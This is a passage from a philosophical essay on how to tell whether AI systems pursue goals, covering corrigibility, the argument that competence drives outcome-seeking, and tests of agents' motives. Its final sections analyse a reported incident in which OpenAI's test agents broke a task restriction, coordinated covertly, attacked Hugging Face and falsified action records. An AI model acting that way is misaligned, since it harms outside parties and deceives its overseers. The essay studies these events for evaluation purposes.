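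Adding up a reward for each moment avoids this problem but still permits trades between moments. A controller that earns a point for every hour at 20°C should allow an hour of cold if this leads to two extra hours of warmth later. A nurse who has to keep a patient's room warm might rightly refuse this trade.

A description of keeping a promise has to mention who acts and when, so it describes a course of action rather than a future state. Suppose someone promises to return a book by Friday. If a thief steals the book from the borrower, regrets it and posts it to the owner, the owner has the book but the borrower hasn't kept the promise. Nor can the goal be to have as few broken promises as possible, because then the borrower should break this promise whenever that would lead two other people to keep theirs, which isn't what we expect of someone who keeps promises.

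A system that obeys a rule, such as never lying, may not be aiming at any outcome. A commenter on Byrnes's essay replies that later states contain records of earlier events, and imagines a logbook of everything that happens. A ranking of trajectories then becomes a ranking of what the logbook says at the end. But if the system can alter the logbook, it can lie and then change the entry to say it didn't. Byrnes answers that if nobody can alter the logbook, it is more helpful to say that the preference is about the history and that the logbook is a detail of how we built the system.

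In principle, the future always contains a record of whether a system told the truth, because under the basic laws of physics two different states of the whole world never become the same. But treating "tell the truth now" as a preference about that record would make it a preference about the arrangement of all the atoms in the universe, which nobody could use to predict anything.

A preference for doing something in a certain way can sometimes be restated as a more detailed outcome. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, give the example of someone walking to a park. If the walker cares only about getting there, all the routes are equivalent. If they also want coffee, the routes that pass their favourite café form one group and the rest form another. Being in the park with coffee is still a future state, but being there after a walk by the river is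 one only if we count the walker's memory or muddy shoes as part of the state.

Amir and colleagues turn the example into a general definition. An *experience* is a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. A *telic state* is a class of distributions that the goal treats as equivalent. For a hungry rat in a maze, two policies that are equally likely to reach food belong to the same telic state, even if their routes differ. Once the rat is thirsty, the same policies belong to different telic states. The goal therefore determines which differences matter, whereas on most other accounts the observer has to choose the variables before asking about the goal.

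This definition covers the hospital robot and the walk by the river. It is also more permissive than a utility function on trajectories. Someone could prefer to take the river path on exactly half of their walks, which is a target frequency like the one in the first section, and no utility function on single walks can express that preference. But because the definition is so permissive, it doesn't exclude the twitching robot, since we can always rank the robot's own distribution of experiences first. The definition also concerns only what the system experiences, so a borrower tricked into thinking that the book was back would count as having everything they wanted.

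### Practices and standards

Amir and colleagues say that an animal's need to predict and control its surroundings doesn't easily explain play and creative activity. These activities are also hard for an account based on outcomes to explain. Someone who dances for pleasure isn't dancing in order to reach the last step. We could restate their goal as "dancing is going on" and add up the minutes, but that description would fit someone paid by the minute to dance equally well.

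In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes a child who doesn't care about chess but agrees to play for sweets, with extra sweets for winning. While sweets are the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat if nobody will notice. But the child may come to value things that only games like chess provide, such as a particular kind of analytical skill, and winning by cheating doesn't provide those. MacIntyre uses the term *practice* for an activity that has such goods of its own and standards for doing it well.

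The child aims at checkmate before and after the change, so the moves in an ordinary game may not show why the child is playing. Offering the child a way to cheat without being detected would be more informative. If practices guide an agent in this way, the agent still selects outcomes, but only within the activity, and reaching the same outcome by other means would be pointless.

A defender of the outcome account would be partly right to say that the child is now after enjoyment, which is a later state of the child, because a child who stopped enjoying chess might give it up. But enjoyment is a poor explanation of why the child moved the bishop and not the knight, because to explain that choice we need to know what counts as good chess.

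Hill, Oderberg, Austin and their co-authors hold a related view of living things, that purposeful behaviour follows normative patterns of action, which a system can get right or wrong. By this standard, an insect that lays its eggs on a car bonnet has made a mistake. The view suits rules and ways of doing things, because getting something right doesn't have to mean reaching a later state. But something has to set the standard. If past selection sets it, the view has the same difficulties as explaining goals by history. If observers set it, they could call even a missed twitch a mistake.

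We can test for a standard much as we test for a target. If someone pushes a hospital robot that keeps left over to the right, we can see whether it moves back and keeps left in the next corridor too. If it does, it is restoring a pattern, whereas the robot in the earlier example returned to a dock.

Tests that change an action's consequences need more care, because they can make promise-keeping look like habit. A borrower who returns a book that neither they nor the owner still cares about would fail the devaluation test, as an overtrained rat does, but may have thought carefully about the promise to return it. A better test is to have the owner release the borrower from the promise. A borrower who was keeping the promise then has no reason to return the book, while one acting out of habit will probably return it anyway.

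### Does competence push towards selecting outcomes?

People can follow rules and pursue outcomes at the same time, but it is less clear how much rules would shape a very capable AI system's behaviour. In a 2021 exchange with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that competence at hard tasks pushes a system towards selecting outcomes. Suppose a task takes 20 steps with ten options each, and only one of the 10²⁰ possible sequences works. A system that ignores where the sequences lead has practically no chance of finding the right one, unless someone has already built the answer into its rules. Yudkowsky has suggested picturing an AI that maximises paperclips as a faulty time machine rather than a mind. Like his Outcome Pump, it produces whatever outputs lead to more paperclips.

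Training can add to this pressure. In a comment on Shah's essay, Yudkowsky argues that if training grades later outcomes, strategies that go in circles will score poorly, so a preference for them is unlikely to survive. This is a good reason not to expect training for hard tasks to produce anything like the twitching robot, but it assumes that people train AI systems this way. Shah claimed only that we can't infer goals from intelligence alone, and he treated what people are likely to build as a separate question.

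Ngo argues that agency is a set of abilities that training has to develop, and that a system trained to answer questions might lack some of them. Finding a plan also differs from pursuing its outcome. A route planner compares routes by where they lead and how long they take, but it doesn't try to get anyone to their destination. So the argument from competence shows that something must select the plan by its outcome, but a different system can carry the plan out.

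One answer is that a route planner relies on a map someone gave it, while the hardest tasks require a system that builds its own model of the world. Another is that if people carry out a plan they don't understand, it makes little difference that they are the ones acting. Both points are somewhat persuasive, but neither shows that the planner itself has a lasting goal.

Byrnes accepts that powerful AI systems will probably have preferences about the distant future, but says they can have others too. He is interested in *corrigibility*, which means that an AI system lets people switch it off or change its goals. He imagines a system that scores every plan on how well it fits "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control", then picks a plan that does well on both. He points out that people already handle concepts that extend over time,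 such as "going to the football game", which includes what they do now as well as what they expect during and after the game. He also notes that people have both kinds of preference and have still invented rockets. He concedes that a system that cared only about paperclips would make more of them.

If the system takes a plain average of the scores, a plan that scores 10 for paperclips and 0 for human control beats one that scores 4 and 5. A minimum score for control would prevent this, but only if the system recognises control correctly. A chess program can be good at winning without ever making an illegal move because the rules define exactly which moves are legal, but nobody has such an exact definition of human control. One commenter on Byrnes's essay warns that a powerful search for plans that work would also find plans that fool the system's check for control.

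Another commenter complains that the proposal is too vague to test and asks for a mathematical version, or at least one in a toy world. Corrigibility researchers had already tried utilities that depend on a system's actions and observations along the way, so the restriction to future states can't be the whole reason the problem has been hard. Byrnes replies that nobody knows how to formalise learned concepts of this sort. He says he was rebutting an argument that this line of research must fail, not claiming to have a plan that will work, and that he has since become somewhat more sceptical of it.

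The argument from competence seems right about the part of a system that solves a hard problem, but it doesn't show that outcomes explain everything the system does. An architect chooses a design because the building will stand, but may still refuse to copy a rival's drawings. An AI agent's success at a hard task is good evidence that something selected its steps for the outcome they would lead to. It is much weaker evidence about whether the agent would break a rule to reach that outcome, because the rule may never have been an obstacle.

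## Judging whether a language-model agent is pursuing a goal

In July 2026, a rule became an obstacle for language-model agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness, and OpenAI told it that any other way in would count as a failure. Some exercises were impossible under this rule, and many of the agents assigned to them looked for ways to cheat. They also found a way to exchange messages that OpenAI had not intended, and about 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data.

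These details come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to work from. People have named several goals for the attack, such as stealing answers, finding out how the exercises were scored, or doing what another agent had asked. Before choosing among them, we have to decide what is supposed to have the goal.

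### Weights, characters, runs and groups

There are at least four candidates:

- the model's *weights*, which do nothing until someone gives the model some text;
- the *character* the model plays, such as a polite assistant or a ruthless hacker;
- a single *run*, including its prompt, its tools and everything it has read and written so far;
- a *group* of runs that work together.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. Most of them therefore had the same weights, but they didn't all behave the same way. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, put the idea to the others, and dropped it when one of them objected. A claim about the weights therefore has to be about how often runs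 do something in given conditions, such as "most runs of this model join an attack in conditions like these", rather than "this model wants to attack Hugging Face".

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare a model to an actor. An actor can play a gangster who injures his rivals, and improvise convincingly in new scenes, but this tells us little about what the actor wants or will do after the show. This is a good reason not to ascribe a character's goals to the model's weights, but a model that plays a hacker and has working tools can still do real damage while playing the part. Distinguishing the character's goals from the model's matters mainly for prediction, because a goal that belongs to the character should disappear when a different prompt produces a different character.

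The case for a group goal is that the project outlasted its members. The agent that started the main message board passed its research to a later agent with the same exercise, and that agent then directed hundreds of others. For days, agents looked for a general way to fool the scoring program and tried other approaches when one stalled. This behavior shows persistence and plasticity in Nagel's sense. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own exercise because the results would help the other agents.

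Those experiments would be hard to explain if each agent wanted only to pass its own exercise. But many of the volunteers had little of their budget left or believed they had already failed, so they weren't giving up much. An individual agent might also have its own goal of helping others. We can predict what the group will do while it stays together without settling whether the goal belongs to the group or to individual agents. The distinction would matter to someone who planned to separate the agents, since an agent's own goal should survive the separation and a goal that exists only in the group may not.

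### The goal in the prompt and goals from training

An agent's prompt usually states a goal, but training may have given the model others. We can't tell which goal the agent is pursuing while they all lead to the same behaviour, just as we couldn't tell whether the CoinRun agent was pursuing the coin or the end of the level while the coin was always there. If an exercise is possible, an agent that wants to follow its instructions and one that wants a passing score both attack the specified weakness. If it is impossible, the first should report that it can't be done, and the second should look for another way to pass. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its exercises are impossible, so OpenAI had unintentionally included cases that could distinguish the two goals.

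The reports on the incident seem to disagree about whether the agents pursued their assigned goals. OpenAI described the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", while Axios' *Scoop* (2026) presented the incident as evidence of how aggressively agents may pursue the objectives people assign them. The two descriptions differ over what the assignment was. The agents pursued it aggressively if it was only to get a pass, but abandoned it if it included the restriction to one weakness.

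OpenAI's description seems better, because the restriction was explicit and the agents discussed it at length. That suggests the goal of passing by any means came partly from training. We can't be sure, since the prompt mentioned failure and may have drawn attention to the score. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

### How much of its ability a model uses

A model may fail at the goal in its prompt because it isn't able to reach it or because it doesn't try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

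$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of ability} - \text{random performance}}$$

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks, which are 9.2, 8.8, 7.5, 6.5 and 5.5 cm high. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If the model made full use of its abilities, it would reach 18 cm. It actually averages 17 cm, so its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or two thirds.

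The model isn't told the heights. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. If it measures the 8.8 cm and 7.5 cm blocks once each, it will rank them the wrong way round about 13% of the time. If it measures each block nine times and averages the results, it will rank them wrongly less than 0.1% of the time.

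Everitt and colleagues test how well a model can measure by giving it a separate task in which it only has to estimate the height of one block. They record its errors. In each of 10,000 simulations, they add similar errors to the true heights and build the tower that looks tallest. The average height of those towers is their estimate of how tall a tower the model would build if it fully used its ability.

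The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with three, four and five blocks and 30 runs of each task. Besides building the tall tower, the models had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible, build such towers despite random errors and distracting passages from Wikipedia, and do the same without knowing the heights.

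All eight models took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, but it measured each block once and built a poor tower. No model was clearly making full use of its abilities on the tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the others when they also had to decide what to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

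The weak point of the method is that a model also has to make an effort on the small task. The following figures are invented:

| Model | Average tower | Predicted from the small task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful on the small task, careless on the large one | 17 cm | 18 cm | 2/3 |
| Bad at measuring, but does its best on both | 16.5 cm | 16.5 cm | 1 |
| Good at measuring, but equally careless on both | 17 cm | 17 cm | 1 |

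The model in the last row gets full marks because its carelessness looks like a lack of ability. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones, which is plausible and fits their results. A model could also lose marks because it doesn't understand how the small tasks combine, although judging from the logs, the models nearly always understood this.

The measure covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained a model to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times. A low score may therefore mean the model is pursuing a different goal. Newer models have superseded all eight models tested, so the scores are of little use for judging a current agent, but anyone can apply the method to one.

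The formula couldn't be applied directly to the impossible exercises in ExploitGym. If performance means solving the exercise as instructed, random behaviour and the best possible behaviour both score zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The same problem arose with the mouse in the corridor without cheese. If performance means getting a pass by any route, some agents might score highly.

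### Interpretationists and their critics

Some philosophers think we can work out what a language model wants much as Dennett would, by asking what explains its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from the view that models are like photocopiers or printing presses, which transmit what people have written. To the objection that models write new text, they reply that new text may inherit its meaning from old text. They find it harder to explain on this view how a model could use a new name to refer to a new thing, which would be easy to explain if models had beliefs, desires and intentions of their own.

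According to *interpretationism*, a system has these attitudes if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald stress that on this view very simple creatures might have attitudes, and having them doesn't require consciousness. So if "it wants to know how the exercises are scored" explains an agent's behaviour well, then according to interpretationism the agent does want to know that.

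Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act, rather than relying on behaviour alone. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that methods for looking inside models are too fragile to settle whether they have anything like beliefs or desires, and want to ground the study of model internals in behaviour. Their criticism fits GPT-OSS-20B, where Arghal and colleagues could decode a map but couldn't change a move by editing a single layer. It seems too strong for the Sokoban network, because when researchers edited the plan, the agent followed the edited version.

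Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worry about how easily people find goals in a model's behaviour. They compare research on *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and people took this as evidence of real language. Then Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. In his longest "sentence", which had 16 signs, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange. Terrace also found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

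They find similar problems in the research on AI. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. In fact, a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model, which couldn't browse the web itself. In another study, researchers counted how often a model hacked a chess game, but their definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which could just have been bad ones.

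They also think that the cover story often has too much influence on how people interpret a result. If a model is told to achieve its goal at all costs and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps going, the result sounds alarming. Nobody would be alarmed if a model was told to recommend one dessert, was also told that another is better, and wavered between them, although the structure is the same. A study could include the dessert version as a control to show whether models treat shutdown differently.

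An interpretationist can accept nearly all of this. On their view, a system has an attitude only if the attitude explains its behaviour *well*, and a goal doesn't do that if "the model follows instructions" explains the behaviour equally well. They might add that a model that follows instructions still has the goal of doing as it is told. It still matters which goal the model has. As Summerfield and colleagues point out, a fully compliant model can do harm, but at least people can tell it what to do.

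Tests that change an action's consequences can help here. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes one with GPT-4. When a user wrote that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, the model recommended the aspirin, provided the user wasn't allergic. The paper concludes that GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user. By the standards of Summerfield and colleagues, one such exchange is an anecdote. The evidence would be stronger if the advice changed in the same way across many differently worded requests, and didn't change when the user added something irrelevant, such as that a taxi was on the way.

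### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The attack is better evidence than most of what Summerfield and colleagues criticise. Nobody wrote a story to tempt the agents into it, and we have counts as well as anecdotes. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that over 90% soon joined. However, there was no control group, and the agents were already in a hacking test with reduced safeguards, so OpenAI had partly chosen the hacker character they played.

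An early account, repeated in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that the agents broke in to steal solutions. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The best evidence for this is that the agents continued after they had worked out how to produce the answers, which they had no reason to do if the answers were their only goal. They continued because they expected the scorer to also check the record of how they got each answer and reject any obtained in the wrong way.

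In fact, OpenAI hadn't implemented any such check, and METR believes the agents could have passed by handing in the answers. The agents' efforts matched their false belief about the scorer, just as the delivery drone's mistake matched its faulty map. This is good evidence that the agents were acting on a representation of how to pass.

METR also had an AI system tag the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several tags.

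| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two tags, so we can't tell from the tags alone which reason mattered more. When METR asked for each agent's main motive, the answer was learning about the scorer for about 60% of agents and getting solutions or records for about 30%. METR adds that these motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent may have wanted the records in order to learn about the scorer.

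Levine claimed that the agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face from another AI agent. If this means that another agent assigned them the job, the tags support it for only about a quarter of the 100 agents. If it means that they got the idea from other agents, it is probably true of most of them, since the attack was already under way when they joined. Levine's claim about the hacking also doesn't contradict METR's, which is about what the hacking was for. At least 22 of the 25 agents with the assignment tag also had the scorer tag.

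The explanations do make different predictions about what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose we could run the agents again in a sealed simulation and change one thing at a time:

| Change | An agent that wants its own pass | An agent that wants passes for the whole group | An agent that does what other agents ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gets full details of the scorer by legitimate means | Loses interest in the attack | Shares the details and loses interest | Continues if asked |
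| It learns that it has already passed | Stops | Continues | Continues if asked |
| Others want help with something that can't affect anyone's score | Ignores them | Ignores them | Helps |
| It sees a chance to attack, but nobody mentions it | Attacks | Attacks | Does nothing |

The evidence suggests a mixture. The agents that sacrificed their own exercises don't fit the first description, and the agent that stayed out of the attack doesn't fit any of them well. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might have led them to treat messages from other agents as instructions. It would also help to know whether agents with possible exercises joined the attack as readily as those with impossible ones.

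METR couldn't run experiments like these on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Someone could run them on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it accounted for only about one agent in twenty and might behave differently.

### How far stated reasoning counts

Most of the evidence about motives comes from the agents' *chains of thought*, the text they wrote to themselves as they worked. Two facts give some reason to trust this text, perhaps even more than the record of the agents' actions. The agents tried to falsify that record, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small falsifications that worked, but METR found no similar interest in altering their reasoning. OpenAI also tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the agents had probably learned little about making theirs look good.

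A model's chain of thought can leave out something that affected its behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers gave models a hint about the answer to a question. The models often changed their answer to match the hint, but mentioned relying on it in only 20–30% of cases.

A chain of thought can also include reasons that have no effect. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their exercise, and some asked whether it was ethical, but very few held back. One noted that attacking outside infrastructure wasn't intended and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anyone who read only as far as the hesitation would have predicted the wrong action. (The rest of the sentence isn't much help in choosing between explanations, because it mentions both the impossible exercise and the other agents.)

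Stated reasons deserve more weight when they predict something we wouldn't otherwise expect. One agent prepared a risky experiment on the scorer, then wrote that the danger to its own exercise was greater than the likely benefit, and removed the experiment minutes before finishing. Its reasoning explains both preparing the experiment and abandoning it. The evidence would be stronger if researchers could replay the run from just before the decision, lower the estimate of the risk, and see the agent go ahead.

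The 97 scorer tags are stronger evidence that the agents cared about the scorer if agents with other motives would rarely have written the same thing. The message board was full of talk about the scorer, so agents that were just following the others might also have mentioned it. If 80% of these followers would have done so, a mention is only 0.97/0.80, or about 1.2, times as likely from an agent that cared about the scorer, which is hardly any evidence. If only 10% would have, it is 9.7 times as likely. Nobody knows the real figure, but we could estimate it by giving agents exercises they have already passed and putting them on a board where everyone talks about the scorer.

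The tags may also be unreliable, because METR had no time to check them carefully. The transcripts were so long that it left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR couldn't rule out that they had been deliberately misleading, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models in the attack. It would be sensible to have people tag a random sample without seeing the AI system's tags, and then compare the two.

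Evidence from written reasoning may become harder to get. Levine notes that newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing out a chain of thought. If such a model never mentions a goal, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't have one. Investigators would have to rely more on changing the consequences of the model's actions and on examining its activations, although written statements would still help them choose which goals to test.

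### Writing a verdict

"The AI wanted to cheat" doesn't identify the system, the outcome or the kind of claim, so it is hard to know what would count against it. A useful verdict has to include all of these, along with the evidence and the explanations that remain. For the July incident, it might look like this:

| Part of the verdict | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Individual runs with impossible exercises that joined the attack, each with its prompt, tools and messages from other agents |
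| Candidate goal | A passing score, for itself or for other agents, with information about the scorer as a means |
| Strength of claim | Representation, with moderate confidence. Sensitivity is likely but untested. Tendency is unproven, since the agents found no general way to get a pass that they trusted |
| Tests passed | They tried several approaches over several days. They continued after they had the answers. Their efforts matched a false belief about the scorer. Most of them stated reasons that fit |
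| Tests not run | Deliberate changes to the consequences, control groups, and examination of activations |
| Rival explanations | They were doing what other agents asked, playing the part of hackers, or repeating a habit of cheating from training. The tags may also be wrong |

The agents got into Hugging Face, so the attack is strong evidence of a tendency to break into the site. But METR found that the attack produced little that would help the agents trick the scorer, and in their wider project they hadn't found a general way past the scorer by 13 July, when the period under investigation ended.

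If we name the internal research model as the system instead, the same evidence supports much less. It shows that most of the model's runs on the message board joined an attack when they were in a hacking test and other agents were already taking part, but not that the model has a lasting goal of getting passing scores. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a prototype that the company never intended to release, but the same caution applies to a model that someone plans to use. A company that wants an agent to do its accounts should test it on some that can't be balanced honestly, to see whether it reports the problem or invents a figure.
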